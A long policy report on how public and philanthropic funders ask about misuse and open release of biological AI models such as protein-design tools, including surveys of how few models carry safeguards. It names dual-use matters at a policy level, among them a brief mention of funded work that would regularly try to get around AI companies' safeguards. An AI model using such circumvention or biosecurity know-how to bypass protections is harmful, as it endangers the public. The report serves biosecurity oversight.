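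Since May 2026, UKRI has included structured policy questions in all new funding opportunities, and applicants for research grants and fellowships must complete them. According to UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, applicants must explain how others could misuse their research and what they will do about it, taking into account "research tools and technologies and all intended outputs". If they think the question is irrelevant, they can say so. A broader question on ethics still asks them to show how they will minimise harms such as misuse.

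Outside reviewers then consider whether the work is justified and whether the applicants have dealt adequately with the risks and alternatives. At NIH, by contrast, peer reviewers never see the data-sharing plan. But UKRI does not require any reviewer to understand biosecurity, and scientists who can judge a model's accuracy may know little about how somebody would misuse it. UKRI can make up for this by seeking more expert advice before it makes an award.

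### How Horizon Europe handles openness

Horizon Europe grantees must make their peer-reviewed papers freely available as soon as a journal publishes them. They must also write a data management plan and make their data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", so they must share it unless they can justify an exception.

According to *Horizon Europe Open Science requirements in practice*, a set of slides by England, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), grantees must describe any software, models or other tools that a reader would need to check a paper's conclusions, and explain how to get access to them. Making the tools open to everyone is "best practice" unless legitimate interests or other constraints apply. Papers normally need a licence that lets anyone reuse them, but a model can have a different licence.

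Grantees must also provide digital or physical access to the results needed to validate a paper's conclusions, again with exceptions. Horizon Europe defines a project's results broadly enough to include a model's weights, so European grantees probably have a clearer duty than NIH grantees to let others check a model. But they might be able to meet that duty without publishing the weights, for example by offering a web service or a supervised visit.

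The scoring of applications may add to the pressure to publish. In most of Horizon Europe, evaluators consider open science when they judge a proposal's excellence, and they can reward practices such as opening software and models. (The European Research Council, which awards grants under the same programme, does not score open science.) Applicants might therefore gain points by promising open weights, and they have to make that choice before any ethics or security expert has read the proposal.

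### Where Horizon Europe asks about misuse

The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks grant applicants about misuse on two separate forms. Its *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) has nine categories of ethical issue, such as animals, personal data and AI, and treats misuse as an issue that cuts across them. It suggests asking whether a project's methods, technologies or knowledge could harm people, animals or the environment if modified or enhanced. But applicants must report anything that could lead to biological weapons in a separate Security Issues Table. Someone who read only the ethics form could easily conclude that the Commission is more concerned about surveillance and discrimination than about pandemics.

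*Security Appraisal* (Misiak, 2026) says that every applicant has to complete the security table, which includes yes-or-no questions about the misuse of results. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) asks applicants to think about misuse through prompts such as what would happen if their methods "ended up in the wrong hands". It also tells them to consider risks that will outlast the project, as the risk from downloaded model weights would. Its biological example is a laboratory that reconstructs an extinct virus.

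Applicants who identify a risk must explain it and say how they will reduce it. For example, they could publish only part of the results, restrict who sees sensitive information, or redesign the study to use dummy data. The European Commission explicitly accepts misuse as a reason to withhold results, but misuse is not among NIH's examples of good reasons to limit data sharing.

Independent experts then help the Commission screen the whole proposal, as well as the applicant's answers, for ethical problems. A second set of reviewers may carry out a fuller review before anyone signs the grant agreement. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) lists potential misuse among the issues serious or complex enough to need this second review.

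The security review is separate. If the Commission has flagged a topic as security-sensitive, all proposals under it go straight to "security scrutiny", in which national security experts help to assess them. Misiak notes that the Commission has flagged most topics in its civil security programme. Other proposals are screened first and go to scrutiny only if they seem likely to raise security issues. A protein-design project would probably apply under a health or biotechnology topic, so unless that topic was flagged, the project would reach scrutiny only if the screeners recognised the risk.

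Any resulting restrictions become part of the grant agreement. The European Commission's *Information on security issues* (2022) is the template for recording them. Grantees list each sensitive output and everyone authorised to see it, and people outside the project normally get no access. Grantees need the funder's written approval before changing the list, whereas NIH grantees no longer need permission to change their data plans.

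The template would work for a confidential report, but it is awkward for a model because users must be listed by name. A developer who wanted to offer a protein-design tool to hundreds of checked users would have to name them in advance or keep returning to the Commission for approval. Managed access needs a rule about which kinds of people may use a tool.

### One protein-design model, two applications

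Suppose a university group wants to train a model that designs proteins that bind to any target the user chooses. The group would train the model on public protein structures, do no laboratory work and post the weights online. Most users would want new medicines or sensors, but someone might try to design a toxin.

In a UKRI application, the group would first have to decide whether the misuse question is relevant. It could argue that a general model has no particular connection with pathogens or toxins. That would be hard to defend, because UKRI asks applicants to consider their tools and all their intended outputs, and lists research that may inform the design of toxins among its examples. A good answer would probably cover:

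- what harmful proteins the model might help somebody design, and how much it would add to existing tools;
- whether a safer approach would bring most of the benefits, such as leaving toxins out of the training data or offering a web service;
- how the group will test the finished model, and what result would make it reconsider publishing the weights;
- who outside the project will advise on the risks.

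UKRI does not require this content, so a vaguer answer might also pass. The group would separately say whether it needs an export licence and who its partners are, and UKRI staff would check those answers before making an award. During the project, the group would have to tell UKRI if the risk of misuse proved greater than expected. This partly solves the problem that nobody can test a model at the application stage.

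In a Horizon Europe application, the group would describe how it planned to share the model's code and weights as part of its research methods, and evaluators would score that plan along with the science. On the ethics form, the group would tick "yes" to developing AI. The European Commission asks applicants who tick this box to explain how they will inform users about the system's risks, avoid bias and respect human rights. These questions are better suited to software that screens job applicants than to a model that designs proteins.

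A more useful question on the form is whether the AI could harm society or the environment through its intended applications or "plausible alternative uses". If the group answered yes, it would have to justify developing the technology and describe how it would reduce the risks during research and after release. The two narrative sections on ethics are limited to 5,000 characters each, but the group could add an annex.

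The group would also have to decide how to answer the security questions. The European Commission asks applicants to flag work that "could" result in biological weapons or produce knowledge that criminals could adapt. Read literally, this would include almost any powerful protein-design model. But a reasonable applicant might take it to mean only work with an obvious connection to weapons, and tick "no".

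The British form is probably better at making this group think about misuse, because UKRI asks for an explanation and names the technology in its examples. The European procedure has stronger checks once somebody raises a concern, because security experts can impose restrictions on the project that bind the grantee. Neither funder tells the group what level of risk would make it wrong to publish the weights.

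### The National Science Foundation's protein-design call

NSF, which funds much of the basic research at American universities outside medicine, posted its call for AI protein design in February 2024. The call, *Ideas Lab* (2024), offered up to $40 million over three years to design proteins with uses beyond human medicine, such as enzymes that break down pollutants and sensors that monitor soil. NSF planned a five-day workshop where up to 40 applicants would form teams and pitch projects. In August 2025, it announced nearly $32 million for five teams (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *NSF Announces Nearly $32 Million Investment to Accelerate AI-Driven Approaches*).

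The NSF call favoured sharing but did not require everything to be open. NSF wanted software tools and datasets that protein designers could "readily" use. Any team that built such tools had to include people responsible for making them accessible, including to designers outside the team. Teams could also propose open-source software or data repositories. Projects with several partner organisations needed an intellectual property plan that covered access for future partners, so a company could take part without giving its model away.

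NSF told outside reviewers to look at each proposal's data management plan, but the call did not ask reviewers or applicants to consider misuse. Reviewers judged how far a project would advance knowledge and benefit society. A reviewer worried about a dangerous design tool could have raised it when judging the benefit to society, since NSF's examples of such benefits included "improved national security".

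The award conditions did not mention misuse either. NSF reminded applicants that any iron, steel and construction materials in their projects had to come from the United States. It also reserved the right to evaluate teams after about 18 months and decide whether to fund the rest of the work. The call describes this as an evaluation of progress towards the project's goals, though it would also have been a good time to assess what a partly finished model could do.

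There are reasons not to judge NSF too harshly. It wrote the call before the government published its short-lived voluntary guidance on in silico research, and most of the applications it had in mind have little to do with weapons. NSF's general grant rules also applied, so a project that went on to alter a dangerous microbe could have faced review under other policies. But NSF was funding general tools as well as particular proteins, and the builders of a general tool cannot know everything people will design with it.

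NSF also sponsored a workshop in April 2025 on the risks of publishing computational biology. Participants suggested stricter oversight for riskier work and assessing risks early in a project, according to the National Academies' summary, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). A funder could do both through its calls for applications.

The July 2026 policy and its exemption for purely computational work apply to every federal funder of life sciences research, so a university that trains a protein-design model with Department of Energy money is subject to the same rules as an NSF or NIH grantee. The department is also offering scientists its national laboratories' computing power for AI research. The National Academies urged the department, NSF, NIH and other agencies to create publicly available biological datasets for training AI and to develop advanced biological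 AI tools. If the agencies follow that advice, more projects will fall within the exemption.

### Does the answer change an award?

UKRI and the Commission can both change an award because of an applicant's answer. UKRI can require a formal risk assessment before the research starts, make funding conditional on a review by a local safety committee, or add conditions that let it monitor the risks during the project. The Commission's security reviewers can limit who sees certain outputs, classify them, or reject a proposal as too sensitive to fund. The Commission cannot fund a project that fails its second ethics assessment, and a grantee who breaks the resulting obligations can lose some or all of the money.

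It is much harder to tell how often either funder uses these powers. Misiak's presentation describes the possible outcomes but not how many proposals met each one. Neither funder seems to have published a case in which it restricted the release of a biological AI model.

UKRI says that declaring a risk "will not prejudice funding decisions" as long as the applicants have suitable safeguards and oversight. This is sensible, because researchers who expected to lose funding for declaring a risk would have a strong reason not to declare it. It also means that success rates would be a poor measure of whether the question works. Better measures would be how many awards carry extra conditions and whether applicants changed their release plans while writing the answer.

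UKRI's 2026 question about misuse is too recent to have produced much evidence. UKRI described it as new, but the MRC and BBSRC had agreed to ask something similar in 2005, so the earlier question was apparently not kept as a separate question on the modern form. If the funders had recorded the answers and what they did about them, they could now say whether asking makes a difference. UKRI's structured questions should make those records easier to keep. UKRI could start by publishing how many applicants who build biological AI models mark the misuse question as not relevant, and how often reviewers disagree.

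## What do philanthropic funders require about sharing and misuse?

Private funders of biology generally want grantees to share their results, but few have publicly promised to check for misuse. Wellcome asks for both sharing and misuse checks. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, goes further by requiring applicants to justify releasing an AI tool openly. CEPI and two other funders signed a public biosecurity pledge in June 2024, and no others appear to have joined since.

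These funders' choices also affect models that public money supports. The RFdiffusion3 team, for instance, acknowledged support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and Open Philanthropy as well as NIH. The US government exempts purely computational work from its biosecurity policy, but private funders can still set their own biosecurity conditions.

### Wellcome's rules on sharing and on misuse

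Applicants to Wellcome must plan how they will share their outputs or explain why they don't need a plan. Wellcome's *How to complete an outputs management plan* defines data as quantitative or qualitative information generated during research, including code and software. Model weights fit this definition more easily than NIH's, because they are plainly quantitative and Wellcome's definition doesn't require data to be "factual". But Wellcome does not mention AI models, so a grantee could still argue that weights aren't data.

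Wellcome grantees must make the data and software behind a paper available to other researchers when the paper comes out. Wellcome recommends releasing software under standard open licences and hosting it where the most people will find it, but grantees can instead license software commercially if that would do more for health. *The Wellcome Trust*, a summary from Britain's Digital Curation Centre, quotes Wellcome's 2017 policy as asking for "as few restrictions as possible".

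Wellcome's main reasons for limiting access are to protect research participants and intellectual property. It also accepts ethical reasons for withholding outputs. These could include the risk of misuse, though Wellcome doesn't give misuse as an example. It will pay the reasonable costs of a committee that decides who may use a dataset. A group might be able to use this money to vet the users of a risky model, but only during the grant, and the need for vetting would continue after it ended.

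Wellcome deals with misuse in a separate policy, which existed by September 2025, when Wellcome's *Responsible conduct of research* referred to it. The misuse policy applies to all the research Wellcome funds, including computational and AI work that could pose risks. Universities must show that they have considered how to ensure the responsible use of technologies such as "AI-enabled biological design tools". Researchers must:

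- describe the risks of their work in the application;
- consider lower-risk methods, and justify a riskier one if they need it;
- assess the project's risks before starting, and watch for new ones;
- get independent expert advice on how they manage the risks;
- tell Wellcome if the level of risk changes significantly.

A group that only trains a model would have to do all of this if its model could pose a risk, but Wellcome wrote much of the policy with laboratories in mind. The policy lists computer models among the lower-risk alternatives to experiments. Wellcome offers to pay for biosafety training and staff, but the policy does not mention the cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities.

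The two sets of rules are also poorly connected. Wellcome tells people writing an outputs plan to read its policies on data sharing, intellectual property and the environment, but not the one on misuse. In July 2026, Wellcome's *Grant conditions* still listed the older misuse statement it issued with two British research councils. Grantees must follow all its funding policies, and Wellcome can audit universities and impose sanctions. But a researcher could easily promise in one part of the application to post a model, without connecting that promise to the risks described in another part.

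### The Gates Foundation's rules

The Gates Foundation has firmer rules on openness. According to its *Understanding the Open Access Policy* (2026), grantees must acknowledge the foundation, post their manuscript as a preprint, make it free under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and state where readers can find the underlying data. These rules apply even if the foundation funded only part of the research. A grantee's paper on a risky model may therefore become public before a journal editor has considered it.

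The Gates Foundation also requires grantees to open the underlying data immediately. Its *Data Availability Requirements* extends this to any additional information readers need to understand, assess and replicate the findings. The statement on data must also cover "original software". If a paper's results come from one particular trained model, a reader would arguably need the weights to replicate them, so the foundation may come closer than NIH to requiring open weights. However, the policy does not name models, and it allows for legal and ethical limits on sharing.

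None of the four duties in the foundation's guide concerns misuse. A grantee who wanted to withhold a dangerous model would probably have to rely on the ethical exception, much as an NIH grantee would.

### The Bio Funders Compact

Efforts to get funders to adopt common biosecurity standards began several years before the pledge. In a paper for a 2018 meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposed a shared process for funders and grantees to identify and reduce biological risks. It cited the misuse statement by Wellcome and the British research councils as one example to build on. NTI and CEPI launched the Bio Funders Compact on 20 June 2024, according to CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024).

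The text, NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), contains five commitments. Signatories promise to:

- review biosecurity and biosafety before they fund research;
- assess afterwards whether the researchers follow best practices;
- write a plan for carrying out the pledge that suits their own mission;
- put a person or team in charge of the reviews;
- share best practices with other funders.

The Compact sets no deadline or penalty, and signatories do not have to publish what their reviews find. Its examples of steps they could take include reviewing proposals that involve or could generate highly transmissible and virulent agents. That review would cover in silico research that could become harmful if someone turned a digital design into a physical organism. On this point the Compact is more demanding than the US government's 2026 policy. It is less clear whether a signatory would have to review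 a project whose members planned no laboratory work but intended to give their model to people who might do some.

Signatories could also write biosecurity clauses into their grants. Suggested clauses would require grantees to report changes that create new risks, and would let the funder suspend funding after a major violation. Another would let the funder review data and papers that grantees have already made public, which would be too late for a model with open weights.

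The first signatories were CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund that works on pandemic prevention. In August 2026, NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* still listed only those three, but NTI has described the signatories as a "growing coalition", perhaps because other funders have come to its meetings. HHMI, Open Philanthropy and the Kavli Foundation attended the first Bio Funders Forum in October 2024. NTI reports that participants there discussed requiring grantees to screen DNA orders.

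The second forum took place online on 9 May 2025, four days after President Trump's executive order on dangerous biological research. NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* describes a discussion of AI design tools trained on biological data. The funders recognised that the tools could speed up discovery, stressed that access should be equitable, and wanted people to use them responsibly to prevent accidents and deliberate misuse. NTI does not report that they agreed on any rule. Equitable access can conflict with preventing misuse, because checks on users may be hardest to pass for scientists at small institutions in poor countries, whom equitable access is meant to help.

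### How CEPI reviews AI tools

CEPI has since turned its pledge into a detailed procedure. In *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, Shallcross and Hebbeler present CEPI's first biosecurity policy as support for the Compact. The policy covers nine areas, including AI and other emerging technologies, and CEPI is applying it to new awardees first.

Applicants who develop AI tools fill in a separate form, CEPI's *AI tool risk identification* (2026). It covers chatbots, models trained on biological data, and systems that combine the two or act on their own. Applicants score their tool on four questions:

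- How much more easily could an expert cause harm with it than with existing tools? (1 to 4)
- How far would it lower the barrier for a non-expert? (1 to 4)
- How autonomously does it work? (1 to 4)
- Do the benefits outweigh the risks? (1 to 5)

They then state whether the tool will be fully open source and, if so, justify that choice. They also describe their safeguards, such as leaving harmful data out of training, restricting users or paying outsiders to test the tool. CEPI's biosecurity and scientific staff can accept the proposal, ask for more information, send it for further review, add oversight before funding it, or reject it. CEPI may also require an outside evaluation or managed access, and may help pay for the safeguards.

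CEPI's question about open source reverses NIH's approach, because applicants who want full openness have to explain why. This is probably little extra work for honest applicants, since a group with a good reason to publish its weights can give it in a paragraph. Somebody also has to think about the decision before building the model.

The scoring is less convincing. Applicants rate their own tools, and CEPI sets no score at which it would reject a project. CEPI does not itself explain how a "minimal" increase in the likelihood of harm differs from a "moderate" one, so two careful groups could give the same model different scores. It does refer applicants to an index of biological AI tools by the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

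It is also unclear who must complete the form. In an April 2026 checklist for awardees, CEPI (2026) requires it from anyone "using or developing AI tools to predict or modify viral sequences". This wording is broader than the form's own instructions because it includes people who only use somebody else's tool, but also narrower because developers of a general protein-design model might conclude that they were exempt.

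When describing the safeguards for its own AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, CEPI wrote that no established best practices exist for biosecurity in biological AI tools. It is working with RAND to identify how people might misuse the platform.

CEPI's conditions could also reach data that NIH had helped pay for, since NIH accepts another funder's terms as a reason to limit sharing.

### Would NTI's guidance catch a project that only trains a model?

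Funders without CEPI's resources can use NTI's three-step *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026). NTI recommends applying it only to shortlisted proposals that have passed scientific review, so that funders don't spend time assessing projects they would reject anyway.

The first is a rapid screen. The funder asks whether the project is entirely in silico. If not, it asks whether the project involves a pathogen of known epidemic or pandemic risk, a modification that could make an agent more capable of large-scale harm, or an agent of unknown risk. If none of these applies, the funder applies its ordinary checks and the assessment ends.

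A yes to any of the three leads to a detailed assessment of how likely harm is and how bad it could be. Research that could cause widespread harm should go ahead only if the applicants can show that:

- they will work safely, securely and responsibly;
- they have minimised the remaining risk;
- they expect substantial public health benefits soon, with a plausible plan for sharing them fairly around the world;
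- no safer research could achieve the same public health ends.

In the third step, the funder checks the applicants' precautions. These include a plan for handling sensitive information before publication, and a plan to stop work and tell the funder if something unexpectedly dangerous turns up.

A project that only trains a model goes no further than the first question in this process. NTI tells funders that its guidance for entirely in silico work is "still under development" and that they should use their own or someone else's guidelines. This leaves funders without such guidelines, the ones most likely to need NTI's help, with nothing to apply.

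Even if the funder ignored the first screening question and asked the other three, they would not reliably catch such a project. They might flag the university group that models a respiratory virus, if the virus could cause an epidemic and the funder counted modelling it as "research involving pathogens". The group building a general protein-design model could truthfully answer no to all three, because it studies no particular pathogen and modifies nothing, even though its model might help somebody design a toxin.

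NTI's *Risky Business*, a short introduction to the guidance, makes this mistake more likely. It lists the three questions about pathogens but omits the question about in silico work, and it ends the assessment if every answer is no. A funder who read only the introduction could classify the protein-design model as low risk, while the full guidance would have directed them elsewhere.

Later parts of NTI's guidance would suit an AI model better. In the detailed assessment, NTI asks whether malicious people could repurpose the knowledge and methods a project generates, and the publication plan could cover the release of a model's weights. A funder could apply those parts to computational projects, but NTI has not suggested this, and it lists certain computer analyses as safer alternatives to risky experiments.

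NTI deliberately excluded AI-enabled design that could lead to physical organisms or sequences, and promised a separate framework for it. One contributor, Jassi Pannu, led the paper on dangerous capabilities in biological AI models, so the group knew about the problem. Postponing the AI framework was reasonable if the alternative was to delay advice on laboratory work, where the risks are better understood. But NTI's page on the Compact did not list the framework in August 2026, more than two years after signatories had committed to reviewing proposals.

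### Paying for biosecurity and requiring it

A funder can spend heavily on biosecurity without imposing biosecurity conditions on anyone. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals*. It also paid for NTI's guidance. Under its old name, it helped fund RFdiffusion3. NTI does not list it as a signatory of the Compact.

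Coefficient Giving's 2026 call, which closed in May, states no biosecurity conditions for applicants. The funder wanted projects on air filtration and protective equipment, safeguards for risky technologies, policy, and training people for the field. On AI and biology, it gave priority to tests rigorous enough that a bad result would prompt action, and to safeguards that detect or deter misuse. It limited first applications to 500 words. Selected applicants then go through a one- to two-month investigation, during which staff could raise biosecurity conditions privately.

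Asking about misuse makes sense even for applicants whose purpose is to prevent it, because some of the work that Coefficient Giving wants is itself dual-use. One suggested project would test whether AI models can help experts with novel dangerous pathogens, and another would regularly try to get around AI companies' safeguards. A detailed public report of either could help someone trying to cause harm. According to *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum made publication of a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats conditional on a review of whether the information was hazardous.

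Sentinel Bio signed the Compact and is paying for a laboratory study with the Frontier Model Forum. Wellcome has not signed the Compact but does impose conditions. The table compares the published rules of four funders.

| | Wellcome | Gates Foundation | CEPI | Coefficient Giving's 2026 biosecurity call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the sharing rules name code? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as something applicants may open or restrict | No sharing rule stated |
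| Do they name AI models? | No | No | Yes | No sharing rule stated |
| Is an open licence required? | Recommended for software | Required for papers | No; full openness needs a reason | Not stated |
| Must applicants consider misuse? | Yes | Not among the duties in its open access guide | Yes | Not stated |
| Listed as a Compact signatory? | No | No | Yes | No |

### Why have the largest funders not signed?

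NTI's list does not include Wellcome, the Gates Foundation, HHMI, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative or Schmidt Sciences. The last two are funded by technology fortunes and support AI in science. None of the five seems to have given a public reason for its absence, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

Some funders may see little to gain from signing. Wellcome, for example, already has a misuse policy that covers AI, and signing would mainly add a duty to check on grantees after funding them and to share information with other funders. Its absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that it ignores the risk. Other funders may also review proposals for misuse without saying so, although NTI believes that most funders do no rigorous biosecurity review and that private ones often have few or no safeguards.

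The pledge may also fit some funders badly. It depends on funders judging proposals for particular projects, but HHMI mostly supports scientists for years at a time and lets them decide what to work on. To keep the pledge, HHMI would have to review their work during the award, which would take more staff and intrude further on their freedom. A funder that promised such checks and then missed something would look worse than one that had promised nothing.

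Openness is probably a more important reason for funders of biological AI. Many see free tools as the purpose of their grants. Under its *Global Access Statement*, the Gates Foundation asks grantees to plan how their results will reach users after a project ends. The Compact does not require anyone to restrict a model, but a funder that reviews a model for misuse has to be willing to act on what it finds, which could mean withholding a tool from the scientists it meant to help.

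Finally, if a funder of AI models signed today, it would commit to reviews before NTI had finished the guidance for them. The three signatories could accept that more easily, since two of them work mainly on biosecurity and CEPI had the staff to write its own form. If NTI publishes its framework for AI-enabled design and the large funders still don't sign, the missing guidance was probably not the reason they hadn't signed.

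## Do sharing rules explain why so few biological AI models have safeguards?

Sharing rules are probably only a small part of the explanation. Very few biological AI models have documented safeguards, but most have no documented open weights either, which would be odd if funders were forcing developers to publish everything. No public dataset seems to record who paid for each model, so nobody has tested the effect of funders' rules directly. Other explanations fit the evidence at least as well, including scientists' habits of openness and their belief that their models are harmless.

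### What Epoch AI's survey found

In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), Atanasov, Zanichelli and Denain of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, catalogued 1,196 AI models for biology released since about September 2024. Sentinel Bio, one of the funders that signed the Bio Funders Compact, commissioned the work. The team found roughly 34,000 candidate papers in academic databases and preprint servers. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, and the team kept the papers it marked "maybe" as well as "yes". After a full-text screening, another language model extracted details such as each biological model's training data, safeguards and accessibility.

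People reviewed only part of the result. They checked all the details for 72 "notable" models, which were mostly highly cited, published in a leading journal or built by a prominent group. They also checked every entry that reported a safeguard. A safeguard had to be a concrete action, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data, so a statement that the benefits of release outweighed the risks did not count.

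The survey gives most of its findings as percentages. The numbers of models below are calculated from them.

| Finding | Share | Approximate number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% of all models | 38 |
| Any documented safeguard, excluding frontier language models | 1.4% of the rest | 17 |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% | 30 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | 2.3% | 28 |
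| Code to run the model is public | 58% | 694 |
| Training data are public | 46% | 550 |
| Training code is public | 28% | 335 |
| Weights are public | 23% | 275 |
| Available only through a programming interface | 3.8% | 45 |

The 3.2% figure mixes two very different groups. The catalogue includes frontier language models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They learn mainly from general text, so they are not biological AI models, and 95% of them have safeguards. The published percentages fit about 21 frontier language models with safeguards and 17 other models. Of those 17, about 11 used technical measures added after training, six filtered their training data and one filtered requests or outputs while the model was in use. (At least one model did more than one of these.)

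Risk assessments are just as concentrated in frontier language models. Epoch AI defines a risk assessment as a formal process before the decision to release a model, such as working through how somebody might misuse it or consulting biosecurity experts. Frontier language models account for 60% of the models that had one, and about 12 of the roughly 1,170 other models had one.

The share of models with safeguards does not seem to have changed much in a year. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of a smaller set of about 360 models had safeguards. They noted that the most capable models, such as AlphaFold 3 and EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, tended to have more safeguards. But they prioritised recent frontier models, while the 2026 survey aimed for broad coverage, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

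### How much weight can the survey bear?

The true number of models with safeguards is probably somewhat higher than the survey suggests. The language model worked from papers, so it would have missed a developer who vets users through a website but doesn't mention this in a paper. Checking every reported safeguard by hand removes false positives, but it can't find safeguards that the language model missed.

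The 23% figure for weights may be too low for a similar reason. The software counted weights as open only if it found a passage in the paper that supported this. It may have missed weights that were in the same online folder as the code if the paper stated only that "code is available".

Some models are missing from Epoch AI's data. The team left out about 165 papers that it would have had to buy individually, and it had little insight into models that biotech and pharmaceutical companies keep in-house. The cut-off date also excludes older tools that people still use. This is probably why Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in their hackathon paper *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, could not find the protein-design program ProteinMPNN in the data.

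Epoch AI did not judge whether the safeguards work, and warned that some are easy to remove. For example, leaving virus data out of the training set may achieve little if others can download the weights and train the model further. The survey may undercount safeguards, but it may also make them seem more protective than they are.

The most serious problem is that the share of models with safeguards is calculated across all the models surveyed, whose uses range from drug design to predicting how easily a virus spreads. Protein engineering and small-molecule design account for nearly half of the models. A low share is alarming only if many of the models could do serious harm. The share of dangerous models that have safeguards would be a better measure, but somebody would first have to decide which models are dangerous.

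### Which tools are dangerous, and how open are they?

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to answer this with their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools (Zakaria, 2026). They found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and pathogen property prediction, and narrowed these to 57 finalists. They assessed each tool's maturity, availability and capabilities relevant to misuse, then combined these assessments into a single score.

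RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern. Several of these could help with tasks such as predicting which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were "Amber" and warranted case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29, about half, needed no immediate action.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of evidence on AI risks, reports that eight of these 13 high-risk tools (61.5%) were fully open source. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that dangerous tools are more likely than others to be open, because the score includes availability, so being open helps put a tool in the Red group. The sample is also so small that one fewer open tool would have lowered the share to 54%.

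The index can't show whether funders were responsible either. According to Manlangit and colleagues, it does not name its finalists, which they interpret as a deliberate choice to avoid helping anyone who wants to misuse the tools. That precaution is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't look up who paid for the eight open tools or whether the grants required openness.

### Would compulsory sharing produce these numbers?

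Funders' sharing rules are probably not the main reason so few biological AI models have safeguards. Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented models and depend on grants that come with duties to share. If those duties lead researchers to publish models they would otherwise have restricted, funders are partly responsible for the lack of safeguards. But sharing rules would be the main explanation only if they caused open release and open release was the reason safeguards are missing, and the case for each of these claims is weak.

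NIH's general data policy almost certainly does not require grantees to release model weights, and the survey is consistent with that. It found open weights for only 23% of models, and even if it missed half of the models with open weights, the true share would be only 46%. If funders did require grantees to publish weights, the share could be this low only if most of the models had no funding from those funders or most grantees ignored the rule.

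Developers are also more likely to publish the code to run a model (58%) than its training data (46%), which is the opposite of what the NIH rules would produce. NIH requires grantees to share scientific data but mostly just encourages them to share code. This evidence is only suggestive, because many groups train on archives that are already public, such as the Protein Data Bank, and may see no need to publish the data again. The survey also covers the whole world, with most models coming from the United States and China, and a Chinese university without NIH funding does not have to follow NIH's rules.

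Funders could still have had a weaker effect. The 23% might have been 15% if NHGRI and others had not encouraged researchers to post their models. Such encouragement may matter most to a researcher who has no strong view and wants to be a good grantee. The survey data are not enough to tell whether funders had this influence.

The second step may not apply to most models without safeguards, because there is no evidence that their developers published the weights. About 275 models have documented open weights and about 38 have documented safeguards. Even if no model has both, about 883 models, or 74% of the total, have neither. If the survey missed half of the models with open weights, about 600 would still have neither. Some of these developers may have felt no need for safeguards because nobody else could run their model, but a duty to share would not explain that.

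Open release rules out only the safeguards that depend on controlling who uses a model and how. Developers can still filter the training data, as the teams behind Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 did. They can also test the model for dangerous abilities and consult an expert before publishing it. No sharing rule described so far forbids a risk assessment, yet only about 1% of models other than frontier language models had one on record. This is the best evidence that something other than sharing rules explains the lack of safeguards.

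Funders may still bear some responsibility for not asking about misuse, since a researcher whose application never mentions it has one less reason to think about it. But the surveys don't establish that either, and grant conditions aren't the only thing that can prompt developers to act. Almost all developers of frontier language models assess biological risks before release, and most of them are companies that don't depend on research grants.

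### Scientific norms, journals and citations

Many biologists would publish their models even if no rule required it. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Owens (2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*) that biological data are open because the field exists "for discovery and saving lives". Guerra noted that many of drug and biotech companies' tools and data are proprietary, which already limits access, and was more concerned about open ones, including those from universities and research institutes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise described "strong community pressures" to release models with open weights.

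The behaviour of developers outside universities supports this explanation. EvolutionaryScale released open weights for a version of ESM3, though a company has less reason than a university to worry about grant conditions. The Arc Institute released everything for Evo 2, well beyond what NIH's data policy requires of NIH grantees.

Norms and funders' rules are hard to separate, however, because each influences the other. NIH's data policy came partly from the norm of sharing, since many commenters had asked for sharing to be the default. The policy may also have strengthened that norm, especially among students who have never worked under a different system. If so, abolishing the policy would change little for years.

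Journals and citations could also matter. Journals that require access to code would push researchers to publish code more than weights, which is roughly the pattern in the survey. But the same pattern would appear if funders encouraged code sharing or if researchers found code easier to post.

Publishing a model's weights can bring its developers a lot of recognition. Epoch AI found that 253 of the models in its dataset, about one in five, were adapted from an existing model instead of trained from scratch. Of these, 58 were built on ESM-2, a family of protein models. The papers describing those 58 models would normally cite ESM-2, so its developers gained recognition that they would probably have missed if they had kept the weights private. But few models are built on this often, and researchers who expect nobody to build on their model have little to gain from preparing its weights for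 release, which may be one reason why most don't release them.

Epoch AI's database includes citation counts, so somebody could check whether models with open weights are cited more often. A difference wouldn't by itself show that openness leads to more citations, because good models attract citations whether or not they are open, and their developers may also be more willing to let others examine them.

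### Expertise, technical limits and the belief that models are harmless

A developer who wants to add safeguards may not know how. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects between ten and twenty examples of how developers discuss and manage the risk of misuse, and is intended for people who know that the risk exists but are unsure how to address it. One example is AlphaFold 3, whose developers consulted more than 50 experts before release. A professor with two doctoral students could not easily consult that many, and may not know any biosecurity specialists.

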